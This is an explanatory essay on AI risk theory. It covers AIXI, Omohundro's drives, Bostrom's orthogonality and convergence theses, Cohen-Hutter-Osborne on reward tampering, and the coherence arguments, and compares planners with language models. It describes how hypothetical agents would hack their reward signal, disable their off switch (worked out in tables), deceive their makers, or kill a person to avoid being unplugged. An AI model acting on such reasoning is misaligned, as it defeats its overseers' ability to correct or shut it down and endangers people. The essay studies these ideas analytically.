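# Explicit planners in early AI risk arguments and the revision of those arguments for language models

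## Planners, policies and language models

Before about 2015, most arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control were about the same kind of machine. It uses a model of the world to predict the possible outcomes of each available action, scores those outcomes and takes the action with the best average score. Writers drew conclusions about behaviour from this design, for instance that such a machine would resist shutdown whatever its goal was.

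Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built differently. Engineers train a large neural network to continue text, then adjust it with further training, and never write a step in which the program scores possible futures. Sceptics cite this difference as a reason to discount the older arguments. Other researchers accept the difference and restate the arguments. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) objected that most earlier writing on the risk relied on abstract concepts, many of them from classical AI, that were not grounded in modern machine learning. They then rebuilt the case for trained networks. Who is right depends on which steps of the original argument needed a machine that scores futures.

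An *agent* is anything that receives observations from an environment and takes actions that affect it. Its *policy* determines what it does next based on what it has observed. A policy can be a two-line table or a program that computes for an hour before each move. A *reward* is a number given after the agent acts that measures how well things went. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, including ones that have not happened yet, so that an agent can compare them in advance. A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions.

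The *expected utility* of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The world model supplies the probabilities $P(o \mid a)$ and the utility function supplies the values $U(o)$. An *explicit planner* is a system whose program predicts the outcomes of candidate actions, scores the actions in this or a similar way, and picks the best. A *learned policy* is encoded in the weights of a trained network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its designers wrote no planning step.

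### One choice, two mechanisms

Suppose a delivery van can take either of two routes. A trip on route A succeeds with probability 0.9 and is worth 10 if it does. A trip on route B succeeds with probability 0.5 but is worth 16 if it does, because the route passes a second customer. A failed trip is worth nothing.

An explicit planner calculates 0.9 × 10 = 9 for A and 0.5 × 16 = 8 for B, and takes A. A learned policy in an identical van has made thousands of practice trips, during which training strengthened whatever earned the most reward, and its weights now produce "take A". An observer would see both vans make the same turn every morning.

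Then a bridge on route A starts closing on most days, and A's chance of success drops to 0.2. The planner switches to B only after its world model includes the closures, which lowers its sum for A to 2 while B's stays at 8. The learned policy switches only if training taught it that the choice depends on the state of the bridge. If the bridge was open on every practice trip, the van keeps taking A and averages 2 a trip, when B would average 8.

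Training on more varied cases narrows the gap between the policy and the planner. The break-even chance for A is 0.8, since 0.8 × 10 = 8. A policy trained on many different road reports could learn to take B whenever the reported chance for A falls below 0.8, and it would then match the planner for every reported chance without multiplying anything. But if the second customer places a bigger order and B becomes worth 30, the planner compares expected values of 9 and 15 and switches to B even on a good day for A. A policy with a stored threshold of 0.8 still chooses A, unless order sizes also varied in training.

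| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Planner | Policy trained with bridge open | Policy trained on varied road reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original odds | 9 | 8 | A | A | A |
| A's chance falls to 0.2 | 2 | 8 | B | A | B |
| B becomes worth 30 | 9 | 15 | B | A | A |

Psychologists ran a similar test on rats in the early 1980s. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the dispenser, injected rats that had been trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed it much less than uninjected rats, although pressing had never made them ill. Injected rats trained with 500 rewarded presses kept pressing. Psychologists usually conclude, though some dispute this, that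 the lightly trained rats acted on a predicted consequence and the heavily trained rats acted from habit. Before the injections, an observer had no obvious way to tell the two kinds of rat apart.

### PlaNet, a planner with learned parts

The van's planner was given its probabilities, but real planners can learn theirs. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduces PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a walking robot, using only small camera images as observations.

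PlaNet plans with three learned components. An encoder turns the images and actions so far into a compressed estimate of the present state. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reward model predicts how much reward a state brings. (A fourth network reconstructs the images, which helps training, but the planner never uses it.) The part that chooses is ordinary code, and at every time step it does the following:

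1. It starts with a broad bell curve over each action in the next 12 steps, and so over whole sequences of actions.
2. It draws 1,000 candidate sequences. For each one the transition model rolls the state forward, and the program adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts along the way.
3. It keeps the best 100 sequences and refits the bell curves to them.
4. It repeats the drawing and refitting until it has done ten rounds.
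5. It returns the centre of the final curve for the first action only. The agent acts, receives a new image and starts again from a broad curve.

PlaNet simulates 10,000 possible futures to choose each action. Hafner and colleagues gave it no policy network, so this search is its policy.

PlaNet is clearly an explicit planner, but it falls well short of the ideal in the formula above. It looks 12 steps ahead and ignores everything later, and it evaluates each candidate action sequence on a single sampled future rather than averaging over many, as a true expectation would. In a test on the cheetah task with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, planning about 8 steps ahead worked best. Six steps were too few, and much longer horizons hurt performance because the search space grew too large.

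The planner can also choose an action sequence that scores well only because its model mispredicted the outcome. Hafner and colleagues warn that a transition model with no randomness makes such errors easy to exploit. Ngo and colleagues argue that if the reward model of an agent that plans this way is systematically wrong, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

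Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with D4PG, a method that trains a policy by trial and error and builds no model to plan with. D4PG scored higher on five of the six tasks, usually by a small margin, but it trained for 100,000 episodes and PlaNet for only 1,000. On the walking task D4PG scored 968 and PlaNet 951. The gap was much larger on a task of spinning an object with a finger, where D4PG scored 985 and PlaNet 700. PlaNet won on the cheetah task, 662 to 524. On most of the tasks, an observer could infer very little from the final score about which kind of system had earned it.

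### How a language model is made, and how it becomes an agent

Language models start from prediction. In pretraining, a network processes an enormous body of text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise

$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

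which is the total log-probability that the network gives to the tokens that actually came next. A token to which it gave probability 0.5 contributes about −0.7, and one to which it gave 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The product is a base model. It continues text, and it does not follow instructions: a question may get more questions in reply. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, misinformation included.

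Two further stages usually follow, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) lays out the sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on curated pairs of prompts and good responses, and it begins to answer requests. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives scores for them, and has its weights shifted so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In the older form the scores come from a second network, a reward model, which developers train on people's rankings of competing answers. The newer form suits tasks with checkable answers. A fixed program, the verifier, compares the model's response $o$ to a question $q$ with a reference answer $a$ and returns a reward $r(o,a)$, and training raises

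$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a),\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[ r(o,a) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, viewed as a policy with weights $\theta$.

This expression is an expected reward, which developers maximise through reinforcement learning by adjusting a language model's weights before anyone uses it. PlaNet also maximises an expected reward, but its program does so while acting, by comparing possible actions and keeping the best. When a finished language model answers a question, no verifier is running and no code compares candidate answers; the weights produce one token after another. In the van example, PlaNet resembles someone who does the sum each morning, and the language model resembles someone whose habits were shaped by a long run of good and bad trips.

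A language model by itself only produces text. To make a *language-model agent*, a developer writes a program around it. The program sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser and a command line. If the model's output contains a tool request in a format the program recognises, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model gives a final answer. Notes or files that the program feeds back in later serve as memory. The text so far is the agent's observation, a tool request is its action, and its policy is still the one learned in the model's weights.

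At first, developers relied mostly on this outer program to turn a chat model into an agent. They now also train models to act as agents. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), current methods include training on large sets of tool-use instructions and on records of agents working in many environments, as well as stages of reinforcement learning devoted to tool use.

The basic loop has no step that lists possible actions and scores them, but the text it produces can still contain planning. Given the van problem, a model may write out 0.9 × 10 and 0.5 × 16, compare the two and choose route A. It has then made the comparison in words, though no designer programmed that step. This kind of written working is now routine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers made significant capability gains over the previous year with techniques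 that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before its final answer.

A learned policy also does more than repeat its training cases. Anthropic, Claude's developer, trained it on a small set of chat transcripts in which it advises users about ethical dilemmas. In a separate test, Claude had to handle an ethical dilemma by calling tools on its own. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in that test fell to zero, even though the transcripts contained only conversation. The result is encouraging about Claude, but it also means that the right-hand columns of the van table are harder to fill in for a large network than for a stored rule, because the network's behaviour in a new situation depends on what it generalised from the old ones.

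### Three senses of "this system maximises utility"

People on both sides of the dispute describe AI systems as maximising utility, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A system is a maximiser *by design* if its program computes the expected score of each option it considers and picks the highest. PlaNet does this within a 12-step horizon. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is also a maximiser by design. No computer could run it, but it served as the formal model for much early writing on risk. Given such a system's utility function and world model, one can work out what it will do in a situation nobody has tried by doing the same calculation.

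A system can also be a maximiser *by description*, when its behaviour fits the claim that it maximises something. This is a much weaker property. Before the bridge trouble, "maximises the expected value of deliveries" described both vans perfectly, but afterwards it described only the planner. One could still describe the other van as a maximiser by supposing that it values route A for its own sake, but that only changes the utility function to fit what the van did. With enough freedom in choosing the function, this always works, because any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Such a description is informative only if one fixes the utility function beforehand and it then predicts new choices.

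In the third sense, *by approximation*, the system is a rough maximiser now, and more training, or changes it makes to itself, would bring it closer to being an exact one. Ngo and colleagues rely on something like this. They define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet can meet that definition, and so could a single network with no written planner, if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. A trained system that runs its own search for what scores well on its own objective is called a mesa-optimiser. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks plan towards internally represented goals. They claim only that such planning will become much more extensive, because it makes good use of limited data and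 helps with long tasks.

PlaNet needed roughly a hundredth of the practice, which is decent evidence for the point about data, at least for simulated bodies. But D4PG's results show that a method with no planner in its program can do just as well where practice is easy to get, so pressure towards high reward may not always be pressure towards planning.

Training pressure is also stronger against some mistakes than others. Suppose a half-trained van policy switches to B only when A's chance falls below 0.6, where the planner would switch at 0.8. On a day when the chance is 0.7, it loses 1 point (7 against 8). A policy that never switches loses 6 points on a day when the chance is 0.2. Reinforcement learning responds to differences in reward, so if both kinds of day are equally common, it will tend to fix the 6-point mistake long before the 1-point one. It gets no signal about kinds of day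 that never come up in training. A stored rule gives no guidance on those days, but a policy that had learned to run the comparison inside its own weights would still choose correctly, provided its predictions were still accurate.

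## AIXI and the expected-utility agent in early risk writing

Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, introduced AIXI in a 2000 report while trying to define intelligence. AIXI is the most exact form of the planner in early risk writing. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that most of what people call intelligence amounts to maximising some utility function. He then asked which agent would do this best if it started with no knowledge of its environment and had unlimited computing power.

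AIXI acts in steps. At each step it outputs an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. In the notation that later writers use, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q \,:\, M(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is an expected-utility sum, with rewards as the utilities and a particular rule for the probabilities. It is easiest to read from right to left.

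- $q$ is a computer program that might be running the environment, and $M$ is a universal computer that runs it. Given the agent's actions, $q$ prints observations and rewards. The condition under the last sum discards every program whose output disagrees with what the agent has already seen.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the program's weight, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
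- The square bracket adds up the rewards from the current step to the last one. Nothing else in the equation counts as good or bad.
- The max and sum signs alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. On its own turns the agent picks the best action, and on the environment's turns it averages over what might happen.
- $m$ is the horizon, the last step whose reward counts. Hutter kept it finite because the total reward over an endless life may not settle on any value.

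Suppose two programs fit everything the agent has seen. (Infinitely many longer ones would fit too.) In the first, which is 10 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 13 bits long, the levers are reversed. The shorter program has 8 times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. With two steps left, pressing the left lever first gives an expected reward of 8/9. It also reveals which lever gives the reward, so the agent is sure of 1 on the second step, for an expected total of about 1.89. A fixed plan to press the left lever twice has an expected total of only 1.78. Because AIXI alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over possible observations, its calculation includes the value of what it will learn along the way, unlike PlaNet's evaluation of fixed action sequences.

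No computer can run AIXI because the last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general procedure can identify those. Hutter therefore also described AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. Even for programs of at most 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Hutter conceded that a direct implementation would at best handle toy problems.

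Hutter saw AIXI as an idealised limit, a definition of AI that real systems might approximate, and he was pleased to have reduced the field to "(mere) computational questions". He also recognised that the ideal could not succeed everywhere. In one of his examples, the agent's first move determines whether it receives reward forever or never, and it has no way to tell which move is right. Any agent without prior knowledge therefore fails in one of the two possible worlds.

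### What risk writers took from the equation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of advanced agent theory. Physics students learn how an ideal ball rolls before they deal with dents and friction, and he thought that nobody could understand the complicated cases without first picturing the simple one. He acknowledged that AIXI was unrealistic and used it to teach, among other things, that such an agent would seize control of its reward signal.

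Suppose a person rewards the agent by pressing a button. If a course of action would give the agent control of the button, and the programs that fit its history predict that the button will still work, the equation assigns that course a higher value than doing the task as intended. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, includes a grid world with a special tile. An agent that steps on it can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$, which is the largest number the program can safely handle and far more than the agent could earn by following the rules.

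Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what it was built to measure, but that is a poor proxy for what its designers wanted, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better-specified reward therefore helps with ordinary reward hacking but does little to prevent wireheading.

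In 2003, Hutter warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He thought any machine cleverer than people could do this, whatever its design. But he expected AIXI to leave its own reward wiring alone because hacking it was unlikely to help the agent survive, and he compared this with most people's avoidance of hard drugs. That reasoning fails if the agent can take over the reward signal and then protect itself. By 2016 he had changed his mind. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) wrote that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. They proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function it has to learn, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive.

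Agents that do no planning can also wirehead. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO, a standard method of the same kind as D4PG. The agents could relieve simulated needs themselves and collect a reward for it, though the total reward from this source was provably capped. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved until a modest penalty for relief restored the intended behaviour. AIXI wireheads because that is the best plan available, but here solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked, so a perfect planner would have solved it.

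The equation also drew attention for assuming a separation between agent and environment that no real machine has. Hutter pictured them as two computers that exchange symbols, each with a private memory that the other cannot reach, a boundary Yudkowsky calls Cartesian. AIXI can represent some threats to itself. For example, one of its programs may predict zero reward forever after the battery runs flat. Hutter expected a reward-maximising robot to look after itself for this reason, provided it learned about batteries before the first one died. But the row of max signs assumes that the same agent will still be choosing, by the same rule, at step $m$. No program $q$ can describe someone rewriting that rule, because the rule is not part of the environment.

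In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm thought AIXI-like agents might never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. This makes AIXI an awkward basis for the claim that an AI would resist being switched off or modified.

The indifference to people that risk writers worried about comes from the square bracket in AIXI's equation, which adds up only rewards, so people matter to AIXI only through their effect on reward. Two MIRI researchers, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, later proved something similar for agents with other goals in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function over the final state of each one. The agent's resources determine which strategies are feasible, and it picks the best of them.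 The agent is called indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility.

Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region and get back at least as much as it uses, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. Extra resources never reduce the agent's options elsewhere, so taking them cannot lower its score, and it raises the score whenever the best plan elsewhere needs them. People who live in the region are therefore safe only if the agent's utility function depends on what happens there, and one of the paper's examples suggests that even this may not protect them. The agent will trade with others, but only while it gains more from trade than from taking what they have.

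The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and rest on an agent that finds the exact maximum and, like AIXI, is not part of the world it acts on. They conclude that the informal arguments are correct "insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They treat the planner as an idealised limit, which leaves open whether anything real comes near it.

### Rewards and paperclips

AIXI maximises a number that it receives, whereas the paperclip maximiser, the other famous agent in this literature, wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, whether or not it ever finds out about them. The two kinds of agent would act differently if they could falsify their own sensor reports. An agent rewarded for each paperclip its sensor reports would gain by making the sensor report a trillion. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do this, because it would predict that the false report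 adds no paperclips.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and founder of the company Self-Aware Systems, distinguished utility functions over an agent's internal state from those over the outside world in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). His example was a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can skip the chess and increment the register. If its utility function refers to what happens in the world, it has to play. Muehlhauser and Helm likewise said that by an advanced AI's goal system they meant a utility function over states of affairs, not a reward maximiser.

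Other writing blurred the line that Omohundro had drawn in 2008, partly because of vocabulary. Hutter defines an agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Self-Aware Systems, lists AIXI among theories of rational agents and then writes the utility function as a function of the agent's sensations, which puts the slides on AIXI's side of that line.

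The two machines also choose in the same way. On paper, one can turn AIXI into a paperclip maximiser by replacing the bracketed rewards with the number of paperclips in the world that $q$ describes. But $q$ can be any program, and nobody knows how to write a function that finds the paperclips inside an arbitrary program. Because reward was easier to formalise, early arguments took their equation from AIXI and used the paperclip maximiser as an example that was easy to picture. For many purposes this did little harm, since both machines would gain from resources and lose from interference. The difference matters for the remedy, however, because the trouble with a reward maximiser starts with the channel that carries the reward, and protecting that channel does nothing about a machine that values paperclips.

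### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Omohundro also made a bolder claim in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), arguing that machines of quite different designs would turn into utility maximisers.

1. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and usable energy to achieve.
2. A system with inconsistent preferences can waste these resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and never be better off by their own lights.
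3. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults.
4. A system with no faults of this kind must behave as a rational economic agent, one that maximises expected utility. (Economists and philosophers still argue over how much the theorems behind this step prove.)
5. Such an agent has a utility function, which encodes its preferences, and a separate probability distribution, which encodes its beliefs.

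He contrasted this with evolution, which only corrects faults that come up. A bird once attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month, because its ancestors had never met bumpers. A self-improving machine would look for such weaknesses in advance. In the 2008 talk he added a reason for the utility function to become explicit. Programmers may at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, but a system that expects to modify itself risks changing those goals by accident, so it has a reason to write them down clearly and protect them.

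Omohundro derived a set of "drives" from this, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something in its goals opposes them. In 2007 he listed efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He told the audience to imagine a programmer who writes a chess program and finds that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that values only winning chess games. It gives no negative weight to murder, so if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist.

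Omohundro meant his planner as a prediction about real systems. He told his 2008 audience that systems faced the same pressures whether they were built from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. On his account, a language model that isn't a planner today could become a threat once it can redesign itself.

The weak point of Omohundro's argument is that it starts with a system that can already plan to some extent. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he required at least some ability to model the future effects of those actions. His argument therefore explains how a rough planner might become a more rational one, but it gives much less reason to expect that a system that mostly reproduces trained habits would begin to change in this way. He also allowed that a system would remove irrationalities only where this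 did not take too many resources, and by 2013 he was describing convergence on the best behaviour for a given level of resources. A system could satisfy that description and still run largely on habits, if habits were the least resource-intensive way to get good results.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two theses that do not depend on self-improvement. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. One of the theses, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He argued that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

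Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that move any fully rational agent, because a machine might be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else it takes to grasp those facts. This was his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is worth doing. He also acknowledged that very simple systems may be unable to hold complex goals, and that a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and does not imply that anyone could easily give a machine a goal of their choosing.

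The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. In the standard illustration, a powerful AI told to make paperclips deceives its makers, gathers resources and ends up turning as much matter as it can into paperclips.

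An expected-utility agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if its utility function does not mention survival. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it is left running, but there is a 10% chance that someone shuts it down before it has made any. Its expected total is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If disabling the off switch removes the risk but takes effort that would have made one paperclip, the expected total rises to 99, so the agent does better by disabling the switch. More generally, if $V$ is the value of finishing, $p$ the chance of shutdown and $c$ the value lost by disabling the switch, the agent does better by disabling it whenever $c < pV$. This condition does not depend on what the goal is, so the result would be the same for staples.

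| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, 10% risk of early shutdown | 90 | 99 | Disable |
| Staples, same risk | 90 | 99 | Disable |
| Shutdown can come only after the task | 100 | 99 | Leave |
| Risk of early shutdown only 0.5% | 99.5 | 99 | Leave |
| Disabling works 85% of the time; failure means immediate shutdown | 90 | 84.15 | Leave |

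The last row is a version of a point Carl Shulman (2010) made in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. An AI that might lose a conflict with people has less reason to start one, and its choice depends on how its expected utility from conflict compares with its expected utility from cooperation. With these numbers, an attempt on the switch is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91%. The convergence is real, but it depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom accepted a similar limit for resource acquisition, noting that agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or that have rivals of similar power, may have little reason to expand.

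Giving an agent a modest goal limits its use of resources less than one might hope. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. If another round of checks raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, it also raises expected utility, so an exact maximiser with no better option will keep checking. This behaviour is specific to exact maximisers, since a system that stops once success is likely enough would stop after the first count.

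Every row of the table assumes an agent that predicts the shutdown and compares the two totals. A learned policy might make the same comparison internally, or it might disable off switches because similar actions earned reward in training. If neither is true, the arithmetic does not predict what the policy will do.

Bostrom in 2012 is more careful than AIXI or Omohundro's argument would suggest. His claims apply to any agent that has final goals and is good at means-ends reasoning, with the superintelligent version as an idealised limit. He doesn't say that anyone will build an explicit planner, or even that a goal-directed system must have recognisable beliefs and desires. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned this position into a forecast. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes its claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".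 The forecast also requires that the systems people actually build will have goals of the relevant kind, which Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses don't establish.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on reward

Hutter returned to the reward problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), written with the Oxford researchers Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. They argue that an advanced agent can never fully separate a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

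*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, uses the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent has two theories of what it is rewarded for. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees.

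The full argument needs several assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, so it thinks of the camera theory.
2. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box theory.
3. It weighs the costs and benefits of experiments rationally.
4. The experiment that separates the theories is cheap.
5. Among the actions open to the agent there is some way to take control of its reward.
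6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest over that control.

The third and fourth assumptions matter more than they seem to. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If the camera theory is right, a card that reads 1 adds 0.4 per step, or 400 in all. If the box theory is right, the test loses at most one step's reward, 0.6. An agent that gives the camera theory only a 1% chance therefore expects to gain about 4 from a test that loses at most 0.6. An agent that understands its goal as pleasing its makers would still run the test, because that is how it would find out what pleases them.

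The danger to people comes from the last two assumptions. An agent that controls its reward can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or human meddling. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people would compete with it for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose. This reverses Hutter's 2003 comparison of such control to taking hard drugs, since an agent that plans far ahead can both control its reward and defend that control.

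They keep the early premise that matters most for language models, which is that the agent plans. Their agent is a formal ideal that plans in an unknown environment with a goal it has learned, and their warning applies only to real systems that fit their assumptions. They discuss possible ways to avoid the danger, including agents that optimize only for the near future and agents that imitate people, but have concerns about each. They suggest that policymakers consider banning artificial agents that "plan over the long term with extensive computation" in environments that include people.

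## Whether capable systems must act like utility maximisers

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's warning about reward covers only systems that plan. Other writers wanted a conclusion about capable systems of any design, and they looked for it in the mathematics of rational choice. Their reasoning, known as the *coherence argument*, grew out of Omohundro's claim that self-improving machines converge on rational behaviour, and Yudkowsky developed it further. It has four steps:

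1. If an agent's preferences are incoherent, someone can lead it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that leaves it certainly worse off.
2. Highly capable systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So highly capable systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. Systems that maximise expected utility are dangerous unless their utility function closely matches what people want.

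If capable systems must act like utility maximisers, a capable enough language model would act like a planner even though nobody writes a planning step into it, and the old conclusions about shutdown and resources would still apply. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a version of the argument for this claim premise by premise. It concludes that the argument fails, but suggests that weaker versions might work.

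### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay one cent for the preferred item. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C in exchange for A and a cent. The agent accepts, then trades C and a cent for B, and B and a cent for A. After three swaps it holds A again and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat this, and a thousand rounds would cost the agent $30. Philosophers and economists call this a *money pump*.

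Ruling out such cycles is only part of coherence. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
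- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when it is low enough.

The theorem does not involve trades or losses, so the first premise of the coherence argument needs a separate money pump for each condition, one that works against any agent violating that condition.

In a money pump for independence, an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin flip between B and C to one between A and C. It holds a ticket that gives A on heads and C on tails, and it pays a cent to change the A to B. If the coin lands tails, it gets C, as it would have anyway, and is a cent poorer. If the coin lands heads, it gets B and pays another cent to swap B for A, so it ends up with what its original ticket would have given it and is two cents poorer. The pump assumes that the agent considers each offer separately,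 since an agent that foresaw the second swap could turn down the first.

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest thing to one targets an agent that would never accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. This agent will pay a cent to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. Each cent buys some safety, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, though paying may look foolish. Bales thinks a sensible AI could have preferences like this, for instance if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Theorists can still model such agents formally without assuming continuity, but he worries that these models might constrain behaviour too little to be useful.

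The philosopher Elliott Thornley has challenged the argument's reliance on completeness, which rules out gaps in preferences. Someone choosing between a job abroad and a job near their parents may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the job abroad pays an extra $100 a year. The $100 would sway a person who was exactly indifferent, so this person has a gap in their preferences.

An agent with preferential gaps may be open to a money pump. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A−. If its strict preferences contain no cycles and it can see which trades are coming, the rule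 never makes it act against a preference. The agent avoids the loss and keeps its gaps, so no utility function can represent it.

Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works for his purpose of predicting what an AI will do, whereas Thornley was asking how an AI would decide. The disagreement matters because the usual calculation about off switches puts every outcome on a single scale. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no ranking between 99 paperclips with a disabled switch and 90 paperclips with a working one.

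### How much pressure there is against exploitation

The second premise rests on the pressure for AI systems to become more competent. Developers work hard to make them so, the market favours competent systems, and AI systems increasingly help to improve other AI systems. Being easy to exploit is a kind of incompetence, so one might expect this pressure to remove it. Bales accepts that there is some pressure to make systems less exploitable but doubts that it is enough to remove exploitability entirely.

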